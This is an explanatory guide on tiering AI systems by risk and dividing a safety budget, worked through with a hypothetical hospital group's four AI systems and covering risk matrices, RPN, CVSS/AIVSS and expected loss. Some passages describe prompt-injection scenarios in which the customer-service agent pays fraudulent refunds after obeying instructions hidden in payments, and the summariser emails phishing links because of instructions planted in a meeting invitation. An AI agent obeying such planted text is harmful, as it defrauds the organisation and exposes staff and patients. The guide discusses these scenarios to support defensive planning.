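- Reversibility gets a high score if the harm is hard to undo. The group can correct a refund the next day, but an applicant who never hears about a mistake cannot contest it.
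- Autonomy measures how much happens before a person checks the output.
- Exposure to attackers depends on whether strangers can supply inputs and what they would gain by manipulating them.
- Dependence measures how far staff rely on the output and how well they could work without it.

Severity, the number of people affected and reversibility describe how large the harm could be. Autonomy, exposure and dependence are proxies for its probability, since an organisation rarely knows the failure rate of a system it has just bought.

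Assessors also need to agree on which controls to ignore. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the risk with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. Two agencies could therefore score the same system differently if only one of them regards a human check as standard. The simplest solution is for assessors to list every control they assume is in place.

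### Turning scores into tiers

The hospital group's scores might look like this:

| System | Severity | People | Reversibility | Autonomy | Exposure | Dependence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray triage tool | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| CV-screening tool | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Customer-service agent | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Meeting summariser | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |

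The average uses all the information, but it ranks the agent above the X-ray tool, which is the only one of the four whose mistakes could easily kill someone. Averaging across different kinds of harm is just as misleading. A system that scores 5 for physical injury and 1 each for discrimination, privacy and financial loss has an average of 2, which looks minor, even though the low scores don't make an injury any less serious. A rule that takes the highest score puts this system in the top tier. The Australian tool uses this rule, taking the highest of its eight ratings as the overall rating.

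Multiplying scores can also hide a serious risk. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a risk score is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5, so a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) scores the same as an almost certain but trivial problem (5 × 1). The likelihood scale also needs a unit, because it labels anything below 5% "rare" without stating whether that means per use or per year. If the triage tool misplaces one urgent scan in 1,000, the error is rare for any single scan, but a hospital group with 5,000 urgent scans a year should expect about five errors a year. When one risk has several outcomes, the toolkit allows teams to either weight them or take the highest impact, so two departments could both follow it correctly and get different scores.

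The highest-score rule has the opposite fault, because it can put nearly every system at the top. Suppose that, for each of eight kinds of harm, assessors rate one system in five medium or higher. If the ratings were independent, 83% of systems would have at least one such rating (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). Real ratings tend to rise together, so the true share would be lower, but every extra question on the form still moves more systems into higher tiers.

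The problem gets worse when an organisation applies the rule to factors such as autonomy, which do no harm by themselves. Each of the hospital's four systems scores a 4 or 5 on at least one factor. If one such score were enough for the top tier, the summariser would be placed there with the X-ray tool only because it emails its notes without anyone's approval. All four systems would be in the top tier, so the tiers would not help the hospital divide its budget.

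A workable compromise is to set the starting tier by severity and adjust it using the other factors. The hospital group could have four tiers, with Tier 4 the strictest. A severity score of 5 would put a system in Tier 4, a score of 4 in Tier 3, a score of 3 in Tier 2, and anything lower in Tier 1. A system would move up one tier if at least three of its other five scores were 4 or 5. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so the group should first try them on a few systems whose importance it already understands.

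Overrides then set a minimum tier regardless of the scores, and should only ever raise a system's tier. The US government uses a list to do this. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), hiring is on the list, so agencies must treat AI used in hiring as high-impact unless they determine otherwise, and human oversight alone does not exempt a system. The hospital group might place two kinds of system in Tier 3 or above: those that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and those that read text from strangers and can move money without approval.

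The four systems end up as follows:

- The X-ray triage tool is in Tier 4 because of its severity score alone.
- The customer-service agent starts in Tier 2, since a wrongly withheld refund can hurt a patient but is unlikely to injure one. Its scores for people, autonomy and exposure lift it to Tier 3.
- The CV-screening tool would be in Tier 2 on its scores, and its legal category raises it to Tier 3.
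- The meeting summariser is in Tier 1.

The agent is in Tier 3 even though the AI Act sets no robustness duty for it. Bank supervisors have also started to take such systems seriously. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers customer service as well as credit decisions and includes illustrative risk tiers for AI and AI agents.

Approval for the lowest tier can be almost automatic. In a statement available from ANU Cybernetics, Australia's finance department describes standing approvals for low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with Microsoft's Copilot. Staff who want to go beyond these uses must complete an impact assessment and register the new use. The hospital group could treat Tier 1 the same way, as long as each approval names the permitted use. Otherwise the approval for staff meetings would also cover nurses' handovers.

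### Who may approve an exception

Someone will eventually want to use a system before it meets its tier's requirements. The policy should name a person other than the system's owner who can allow this. The US National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review. The hospital group might let only its board grant exceptions in Tier 4, and let the medical director or finance director grant them in Tier 3, depending on who a failure would harm.

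An exception should suspend a particular requirement until a fixed date and leave the system's tier unchanged. If the board instead moved an untested X-ray tool down to Tier 2, the inventory would list it as a moderately risky system that meets its requirements, and later readers would have no reason to ask about the missing test.

### Owners who understate the risk

The person who assigns a system to a risk tier usually wants to start using the system, and a high tier brings tests, paperwork and delay. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. The organisations classed most of the 433 systems as minimal risk. The court's vice-president warned that they had an incentive to do so, because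 minimal-risk systems face fewer requirements. Many of the classifications may still have been right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes.

A label that changes while the system stays the same is a stronger warning sign. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to their high-impact systems or stop using them. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Environmental Protection Agency's updated inventory that month no longer listed a records system as high-impact. The Department of Energy removed the label from two general assistants, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which exempted them from the requirements. A change so close to the deadline is hard to trust without a published reason, even though an office assistant may well deserve the lower label.

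Vague definitions make it easier to keep a system out of the high-impact tier. Agencies reported 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Tiering forms should use factual questions like that one.

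The other remedy is to have someone else check the score. In Western Australia, the team responsible for AI governance should lead or review each self-assessment, an accountable executive must approve it, and a copy goes to the office that keeps the state's AI register, according to the WA Government. In the Australian federal process, a separate approving officer must agree before a team can skip the full assessment. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome*, a team with even one medium rating must complete the full assessment, narrow the use until the risk is low, or drop the project. Narrowing the use is a legitimate way to get a lower rating because it makes the system less dangerous. The hospital group could likewise refuse any downgrade submitted without a description of what changed in the system or its use.

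### Assessors who disagree

Assessors can give different scores even when they are honest. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) had two people rate the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% of 30 scores and were within one level on 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalised larger differences. A one-level difference can decide whether a system gets a full round of testing.

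Better instructions seem to make severity ratings more consistent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) is a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One researcher rated the severity of the protocol's weaknesses, and eight other people then applied the same written rubric after practising on two examples. They answered narrower questions instead of choosing a severity band themselves, and the researchers worked out the band from their answers, which left less room for general impressions. The resulting band matched the original in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

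Some disagreements between raters would remain even if the form were worded more clearly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI's answers on mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, because they held different views of what an AI should do for someone in distress. An average of their scores would not have represented any of those views.

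None of these studies measured how consistently people assign tiers to whole AI systems, so an organisation should measure this for itself. Two people can tier the same ten systems separately and compare the results. If they often differ, they should practise on worked examples, as AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* recommends. The four raters in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) practised in this way, although they were classifying legal requirements rather than systems. They worked on a sample of 21 requirements and revised the instructions after each round until agreement passed a set threshold.

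The Australian guidance is to choose the higher rating when a case remains in dispute. This is cautious, but it adds to the crowding at the top. If two assessors differ on 40% of their scores, always taking the higher one raises all of those scores above the more lenient assessor's. They should therefore discuss the evidence first and use the rule only if they still disagree.

### Controls that exist only on paper

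Teams often count controls they have not built yet when they assess a system's risk. The Australian form leaves some room for this, because its summary of residual risk includes controls that "have been or will be applied". However, the policy requires agencies to apply the agreed measures before they deploy the system. An organisation that copied the form without this rule could approve a system based on controls that are only planned.

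Planned controls are fairly easy to spot, because the assessment describes them in the future tense or cites a policy document instead of a test result. They also cause disagreements between assessors. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, the two assessors disagreed mostly about controls that the documentation described but no separate evidence supported. For example, a project's documents might mention vulnerability scanning while nothing in its release process enforced it. The researchers settled such cases by giving the control the lower score.

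The hospital group can avoid most of the problem by basing tiers on inherent risk and counting a control towards residual risk only when someone has seen it work. If the agent's vendor promises that the next version will ask a human to approve refunds above €100, the group would not count that control until the version is running and a tester has tried to get around the limit. If the group instead removed the refund function altogether, the agent could no longer move money, so the group would have a new use to describe and score.

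### Whose harm counts

The UK toolkit defines a risk as a potential future event that "affects your objectives", and ISO 31000 also defines risk in terms of objectives. These definitions suit a company that wants to protect its business, but they can lead assessors to score harm to the organisation and overlook harm to everyone else. If the CV-screening tool rejects a good nurse, the hospital group can hire another and lose almost nothing, so the severity for the group might be 1. The table above gives a severity of 3 because the rejected nurse has missed out on a job. The toolkit also includes instructions to look for unfairness and risks to people, and clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 serves the same purpose, but an assessor in a hurry may read only the definition.

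The Australian tool rates harm to the government's reputation alongside seven kinds of harm to the public. The most severe reputational harm is a minister losing confidence in the agency. A system's overall rating is its highest single rating, so a low score for reputation cannot offset a serious harm to citizens, as it could if the scores were averaged. But a harmless system that might embarrass a minister can still get the top rating and take testing time from one that could injure somebody. An organisation has this problem if it justifies its highest ratings mostly by citing headlines, fines and lost revenue.

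The remedy is to score harm to people and harm to the organisation in separate columns, and base the tier on harm to people. The organisation can still spend more to protect itself, but it should record that as a business decision. It also helps to ask the people affected what harms they foresee. *LITMUS* (2026), which describes a method for matching uses of AI to possible risks, cites earlier findings that people's own positions influence which harms they anticipate. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns assessors that they may lack the life experience to appreciate some risks of discrimination.

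For the customer-service agent, the two columns would contain different failures. A €500 refund to a fraudster appears as a loss in the hospital group's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses a patient a €500 refund, the accounts look €500 better, and the group will probably learn of the mistake only if the patient complains.

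## Ranking possible failures and dividing the budget

The hospital group now has a tier for each system, but a single system can fail in dozens of ways. The customer-service agent could obey instructions hidden in a payment, misread a foreign invoice or stop working on a busy Monday. Before spending anything, the group has to list such failures and estimate how much harm each would do and how much it would cost to prevent.

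### Listing what can go wrong

The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, according to *Comparision of Traditional and Fuzzy Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2022). A failure mode is one way something can go wrong. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies the method to medical AI. A team maps the whole process, looks for failure modes at every step, and works out what causes each one and how it affects the final outcome. The analysis groups the causes of a wrong prediction into hardware failure, an unstable model and unsuitable input.

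For the X-ray triage tool, part of the list might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer takes the image | The image looks unlike those the tool trained on | The hospital has replaced its scanner | The tool ranks an urgent scan as routine |
| Network sends the image to the tool | The image arrives hours late | A server is overloaded | The scan waits outside the queue |
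| Tool scores the image | Two nearly identical images get very different scores | The model is unstable | A patient's place in the queue depends on luck |
| Radiologist reads the scans | Routine scans wait until the next day | Staff trust the ranking too much | A collapsed lung that the tool missed goes untreated overnight |

Two of these failures have nothing to do with the model, so the team needs both people who know the work and people who know AI. For example, a radiographer is more likely than a data scientist to hear that a new scanner arrives in March.

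FMEA takes components one at a time, so it can overlook failures that need several things to go wrong together. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), a catalogue of ways to manage risk without probabilities, includes two methods that help. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For example, the agent pays a fraudulent refund only if a stranger's text reaches it, the agent obeys the text, and the payment system accepts the request. Preventing any one of these stops the fraud, so a limit in the payment system may help as much as a better model. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team goes through each step with prompts such as "none", "late" and "other than". For the meeting summariser, the team would consider what happens if it produces no notes, late notes or notes from the wrong meeting.

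### Risk matrices

Once the group has listed the possible failures, it needs to rank them. One way to do this is with a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis and impact on the other. Assessors place each failure in a cell, and the cell's colour, usually red, yellow or green, shows the failure's priority. Matrices are popular partly because people can fill them in without any data.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give the higher priority to the smaller of two risks. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the geometry behind this. If risk is probability times impact, points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid. Because the cells are rectangles, the curve must cut through some of them, so part of a lower-rated cell lies above the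 curve while part of a higher-rated cell lies below it.

Cox set three conditions for a sensible risk matrix. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small change in probability or impact must not move a risk directly from green to red, and equal risks should share a colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

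Even this matrix can rank a larger expected loss below a smaller one. Suppose it divides both probability and impact into thirds, with impact running from zero to €1 million. A 30% chance of losing €950,000 is green, because the probability is in the bottom third. A 35% chance of losing €350,000 is yellow. Yet the expected loss is €285,000 for the green risk and €122,500 for the yellow one.

A risk matrix can do worse than chance when the more probable failures are the less harmful ones, which is a common pattern. For example, a two-by-two matrix might split probability and impact, each scored from 0 to 1, in half. It rates a risk low if both scores fall in the lower half, high if both fall in the upper half, and medium otherwise. If the probability and impact of every risk add up to 0.75, every medium risk is smaller than every low one, measured by probability times impact. A risk with probability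 0.15 and impact 0.6 is rated medium, though its product is only 0.09, while a risk with probability 0.35 and impact 0.4 is rated low with a product of 0.14. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between a medium and a low risk wrong, when a coin toss would get half of them right.

The categories also hide large differences in scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the larger spill gets the higher priority because each incident is more serious. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The hospital group could make the same mistake with its agent by ranking a single €50,000 fraud above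 overcharging 100,000 patients by €3 each, which adds up to €300,000.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Readers also make errors of their own. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people and found that a matrix was not always better than plain text. According to *The Risk Matrix*, a Winton Centre leaflet on this research, people who used one common design got 7 of 18 comparisons right, while those who used a different design got 11.

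Krisper would abandon risk matrices. His research group was developing a quantitative alternative, so he isn't neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic. But a matrix that meets Cox's conditions never rates a smaller risk red and a larger one green. The hospital group could therefore use one to separate urgent risks from trivial ones in an afternoon, as long as it doesn't divide its budget by colour.

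### Risk priority numbers

FMEA traditionally ranks failures by a risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = S × O × D

S is the severity of the failure, O is how often it occurs, and D is how hard it is to detect before it does harm. Each runs from 1 to 10, and a high D means staff would probably not notice the failure.

Suppose the X-ray tool sometimes misses a collapsed lung. The group scores this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence because it is rare, and 2 for detection because a radiologist reads every scan. The RPN is 40. The summariser often attributes remarks in the minutes to the wrong colleague, which scores 4, 5 and 4, so its RPN is 80. A team that worked in order of RPN would fix the misattributed remarks before the missed collapsed lungs.

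The underlying problem is that the scores are ranks, and multiplying ranks has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The choice of numbers can also change which failure ranks higher. On a scale from 1 to 5, a failure with the highest severity and the lowest occurrence scores 5 × 1 = 5, which is less than 3 × 2 = 6 for a failure of medium severity and low occurrence. Krisper lists a common alternative that labels the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The scores then become 16 × 1 = 16 and 4 × 2 = 8, so the severe failure ranks first.

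*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* describes scales that give the top occurrence score to every failure rate above 5%. This suits machine parts, which rarely fail that often, but it suits AI models less well because many of them do. A triage tool that missed 6% of collapsed lungs would get the same occurrence score as one that missed 40%.

Krisper also objects that being able to detect a failure does not make it less serious. He is right if staff detect it too late to act. A radiologist who reads the scan the next morning will detect the collapsed lung, but the patient may already have been harmed. The detection score should therefore count only detection in time to prevent harm, which would raise the D of 2 in the example considerably.

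The car industry, which uses FMEA widely, has replaced the RPN. Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* reports that American and German industry associations dropped it from their joint handbook in April 2019. A table now assigns each combination of the three scores a high, medium or low priority for action, so nobody has to multiply them. Some AI developers still multiply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64 with this formula:

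Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The review gives the developer no credit for a precisely defined method, because it is unclear how the developer scores each component. Without that information, two people could apply the formula correctly to the same hazard and get very different results.

### Security scores

Security teams have their own scores. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its factors include how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how far an attack would expose or alter data or disable the system.

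A CVSS score describes how severe a flaw is, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database publishes only the part of the score that is the same for every user, so each organisation has to add what it knows about its own systems. If a vendor announces a flaw without any details, the database gives it the worst possible score, 10, so a 10 can mean either that the flaw is extremely severe or that information is missing. This is more cautious than the Canadian government's questionnaire, which gives unknown answers the lowest score.

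Traditional vulnerability scores such as CVSS do not distinguish very well between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other schemes to 56 attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model theft. The scores varied little between attacks, though schemes with more general criteria did somewhat better. The method may exaggerate the problem, since three AI models supplied the scores and the researchers averaged and rounded them, which tends to reduce differences. Still, it is plausible that the scores vary little because many of the criteria concern technical damage such as a data breach, and a jailbreak may cause none.

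OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, is developing a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts with the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

- B is the CVSS base score.
- F adds up ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, its tools and its long-term memory. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1.
- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical.
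- M is 1 if protective measures are weak, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

Suppose the hospital's agent has a flaw with a base score of 5.3 that lets planted instructions through. Its factors add up to 4.5, someone has demonstrated the attack, and the protection is weak. The score is 5.3 + 4.7 × 0.45 × 0.97, or 7.4, which OWASP rates as high. If a person had to approve every refund, the autonomy factor would drop from 1 to 0 and the score would fall to 6.9, which is medium. The formula can therefore help the group identify capabilities to restrict. When most of a score comes from the agent's capabilities, OWASP recommends restricting them, since patching the technical flaw would achieve little.

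AIVSS has a serious fault as a ranking, because the more capable the agent is, the less the original flaw affects the score. If all ten factors score 1 while attackers are already active and protection is weak, the formula gives every flaw a 10, however trivial. In OWASP's ten worked examples, seven flaws are rated critical and three high, and one rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP advises users not to average the scores and to treat scores within the same band as equal. A team that followed this advice would have seven equally urgent problems and no guidance on which to fix first.

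Security scores also cover only flaws that somebody could exploit. If the X-ray tool makes errors on images from a new scanner, no attacker is involved, so the failure has no CVSS score to compare with the agent's.

### Expected annual loss

Expected annual loss is the average number of failures in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. If planted instructions lead the agent to pay 80 fraudulent refunds a year at €3,000 each, the expected annual loss is €240,000. A fix that stops half of these refunds would avoid €120,000 a year. The group can add these figures together and compare them with the price of a fix. It cannot do this with a colour or an RPN, because both are based on ranks rather than quantities.

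Multiplying probability by severity is still a choice. Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, describe three ways of combining likelihood (l) and severity (s), both on a scale from 0 to 1. In this invented example, each puts a different failure first:

| Failure | l | s | (l + s)/2 | l × s | l × s² |
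|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.55** | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Moderate in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.13 |
| Rare and grave | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.17 | **0.14** |

The average is hard to defend because it gives a positive score even to a failure that never happens. The simple product is correct for an organisation that cares only about its total loss over the long run. Squaring the severity suits an organisation that would rather have ten small losses than one loss ten times as large.

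Average frequency can be misleading too, as Cox argues in *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*. Suppose one version of a program is equally likely to fail on its first day or after 20 years, while a second version always fails after exactly five years. The first version has a mean time to failure of ten years, so on average it fails half as often. But a hospital that replaces its software every three years has a 50% chance of a failure with the first version and no chance of one with the second.

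The most common objection to putting figures on risk is that nobody has the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that there is little historical data on AI failures, that realistic tests are often impractical, and that the steps leading to an accident can depend on each other in ways that are hard to model. A precise figure such as €240,000 may therefore be little more than a guess. Krisper's answer is to estimate a plausible range for each input. A computer then picks values at random from these ranges thousands of times and shows how the total loss varies. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, prefers simple quantitative models that managers review and correct with their own judgement. This seems the better approach for a hospital group, because people who rate a failure "medium" are also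 guessing, and a number gives their colleagues something specific to dispute.

### Four fixes and one budget

Suppose the group estimates the loss from one failure of each system, including harm to patients, applicants and staff, and gets a price for the best available fix.

| Failure | Expected annual loss | Cost of fix | Share of loss removed | Loss avoided | Avoided per euro spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
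| X-ray tool misreads images after a scanner change | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | 25% | €250,000 | €1.25 |
| CV tool's ranking depends on the file format | €400,000 | €40,000 | 90% | €360,000 | €9.00 |
| Agent pays refunds on planted instructions | €240,000 | €60,000 | 50% | €120,000 | €2.00 |
| Summariser fails on strong accents | €100,000 | €50,000 | 80% | €80,000 | €1.60 |

If the group has €200,000 and fixes the largest risk first, it spends the whole budget on the X-ray tool and avoids €250,000 in losses. The other three fixes together cost €150,000 and avoid €560,000. Any method that ranks failures by size, however accurate, would lead the group to the worse choice, because the size of a risk does not determine how much a given sum can reduce it.

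The group might have a rule that patient harm always comes first. At this budget, following the rule reduces the avoided loss by €310,000 a year. With €300,000, it would make no difference, because the group could afford the X-ray, CV and agent fixes, which together avoid €730,000, the most of any affordable combination. The board should therefore check whether the budget forces it to choose between the rule and the largest avoided loss before it debates the rule.

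Ranking fixes by value for money is better than ranking failures by size, but it can also go wrong. With €300,000, a team working down the last column would buy the CV, agent and summariser fixes, have €150,000 left, too little for the X-ray fix, and stop at €560,000. The reliable method is to compare every combination of fixes. Four fixes allow only 16 combinations, which a spreadsheet can list in seconds.

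Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues more generally against priority lists. The benefits of different fixes are uncertain and often correlated, so two fixes that each look excellent may both disappoint for the same reason. A list scores each fix separately, so it cannot account for these correlations. Cox recommends choosing fixes as a portfolio, as an investor spreads money across shares.

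### Injuries and rare catastrophes

Most of the X-ray tool's €1 million loss consists of injuries to patients, so the ranking can depend on the monetary value the group assigns to them. If that value were high enough to bring the loss above €2.24 million, the X-ray fix would avoid more than €560,000 and beat the other three fixes combined, even with a budget of €200,000.

The patient-first rule therefore gives injury a very high weight relative to other harms. If the rule is absolute, that weight has no upper limit, so the group would have to prevent one bruise a year before it helped twenty nurses who had unfairly lost the chance of a job. A board that dislikes this result can limit the rule to death and serious injury. It could also publish the weight it uses, which would be uncomfortable but would let patients and staff object to it.

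Averages also hide rare but very large losses. The X-ray tool could cost the group €1 million a year by delaying 20 patients at €50,000 each. A fault that occurs once in 50 years and costs €50 million has the same expected annual loss, but if the group has €30 million in reserve, only that fault could bankrupt it.

To distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, minor ones, analysts draw a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. An organisation can then set a limit, such as a 1% chance of losing more than €20 million in a year. A fault that causes a loss above €20 million once in 50 years has a 2% chance of occurring in any given year, which is over the limit. The organisation would have to deal with it even if other fixes avoided more loss on average.

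Estimates of such small probabilities are rarely trustworthy. Limiting the damage is often easier, and *From nuclear safety to LLM security* lists several ways to do so without knowing the probability, such as dividing a system into compartments or designing it to fail safely. The hospital group could install each update of the X-ray tool at one hospital first and wait two weeks before installing it at the others. A bad update would then harm patients at one hospital instead of at all the hospitals.

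### When to buy information first

Some estimates are so uncertain that the group should investigate before it pays for a fix. Suppose the X-ray fix has a 75% chance of removing only 10% of the loss and a 25% chance of removing 70%, which gives the average of 25%. With €200,000, the group would normally choose the other three fixes and avoid €560,000 of loss. If it knew that the X-ray fix removed 70%, it would choose that one instead and avoid €700,000, a gain of €140,000. Since the chance of this is one in four, a trial that settled the question would be worth up to €35,000. The trial would need separate funding, because the X-ray fix uses the whole €200,000.

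Information has no value in this sense if it cannot change the decision. Even if the CV tool's loss were only half the estimate, the fix would avoid €180,000 in losses for €40,000, so the group should buy it without commissioning a study. If a long trial would leave patients in danger, the group should act without waiting for the results or put a temporary safeguard in place before the trial starts.

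An ordinary risk matrix doesn't show which estimates need more work, because a well-studied failure can be in the same cell as one whose rating is a wild guess. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz asked healthcare professionals to assess the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a graphical method that shows a range for each risk. A failure whose range extends from trivial to disastrous is a good candidate for a trial.

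### Attackers who change their route

The agent's fix removes 50% of the loss only if attackers keep using the same methods. Suppose the fix is a filter for instructions hidden in bank transfers. Some of the attackers it blocks will try emails or uploaded invoices instead. If half of all those it blocks succeed by another route, the fix avoids €60,000 instead of €120,000. That barely covers its cost, and would make the summariser's fix the better buy.

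The group should therefore favour defences that work whatever route the attacker takes. A rule that a person must approve every refund above €100 applies whether the instructions came by transfer or by email. Attackers may respond by requesting many refunds of €99, so the agent also needs a limit on the total it can pay to one account.

Attackers may also learn which systems the group protects best and turn to the others. The meeting summariser is in the lowest tier, but it emails its notes without anyone's approval. An attacker could put instructions in a meeting invitation that make it send every participant a link to a fake login page. The summariser's €100,000 loss estimate covers only errors caused by accents. Whenever the group strengthens one system, it should consider what attackers would try instead.

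### Shared models and accumulated harm

The budget table treats the four failures as separate, but several systems may use the same model. Suppose the CV tool, the agent and the summariser all run on one company's language model, and each has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures were independent, all three would happen in the same year about once in 1,000 years. If they always came from the same faulty update, they would happen together about once in ten years. The expected annual loss is the same in both cases, but with a shared cause, the human resources, billing and administrative staff would all need help on the same day, so a plan to borrow staff from another department would fail.

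When systems share a model, one fix can also reduce losses in all of them, but a list that treats each system separately does not show this. Suppose a €60,000 programme of checks before each model update removed 20% of the losses from all three systems. It would avoid €148,000 in losses, more per euro spent than the agent's own fix. Yet it might never be listed, because for the agent alone it would avoid only €48,000, less than it costs.

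The order of purchases also matters. If the group has already bought the three separate fixes, only €180,000 of the three losses remains. The checks would then avoid only €36,000 of losses, so they would no longer be worth €60,000. The group's inventory should therefore record which model each system uses, and the group should recalculate the benefits for each combination instead of adding up figures from separate proposals.

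Small harms in the lower tiers can add up in a similar way. If the group has 40 low-tier tools that each lose €30,000 a year, the total is €1.2 million, more than the loss from the X-ray tool's failure, yet none of the 40 would rank near the top of a list. The group can find such losses by sorting failures by cause as well as by system. If 15 of the tools transcribe speech and have trouble with the same accents, one requirement in the purchasing rules could improve them all.

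The total can also hide how unevenly the harm is distributed. A nurse with a strong accent may have her remarks garbled in meetings, her dictated notes rejected and her calls sent to the wrong department, all in the same week. Each error is minor, and the average harm across thousands of employees is tiny, but she bears far more than the average. Adding up the harm for each affected group, as well as for each system, would reveal this.

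### Minimum protections and the ALARP test

Any method that spends money where it achieves most will leave some systems with nothing. Minimum protections prevent this by setting requirements for every system before the group divides the rest of the budget. For the hospital group, they might be:

- A named person can switch the system off, and staff know how to work without it.
- The system keeps enough records for somebody to reconstruct a failure.
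- A limit outside the model applies to every payment and every other action that is hard to undo.
- Staff have a temporary safeguard ready for changes that could make the system unreliable.

Partial measures are usually much cheaper than a full fix. In the €200,000 example, the three smaller fixes leave €50,000 unspent. For two weeks after each scanner change, radiologists could ignore the tool's ranking and read scans in the order they arrived. If this cost €30,000 in overtime and removed 10% of the X-ray loss, it would avoid another €100,000 in losses. Patients would get some protection at once, and the group could keep the other fixes.

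Brayé and colleagues turn a similar idea into an optimisation problem. For a medical AI system, experts set a ceiling on the risk to each ethical requirement, such as confidentiality or human oversight. Software then searches for risk levels that respect every ceiling while keeping the lowest level as high as possible, so that the experts need not reduce every risk to the minimum. The researchers tested this on 810 randomly generated problems, not on a real hospital's risks. Before the group could use the model to divide a budget, it would need to include the cost of each measure. The ceilings would also need to change, because each applies to a weighted average, so many small risks could offset a grave one. It would be safer to set a ceiling on each serious failure.

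Once the group has met the minimum requirements, it still has to decide when to stop reducing risk. British safety law tests whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some risks are so high that nobody may run them whatever the benefit, and others are so low that they need little further attention. For risks in between, an organisation must take every measure that would reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Court of Appeal set out this comparison in 1949, in a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed.

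The word "grossly" favours safety. If the X-ray fix cost €600,000 and avoided €250,000 in harm to patients, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under ALARP, the group might still have to buy it, because the cost is only 2.4 times the benefit and the injuries are serious. If the fix cost €5 million, or 20 times the benefit, the group could almost certainly refuse. The law sets no fixed ratio, so cases in between depend on judgement. The "technically feasible" standard in Article 9 of the EU AI Act seems to leave providers of high-risk systems less room to argue that a fix costs too much.

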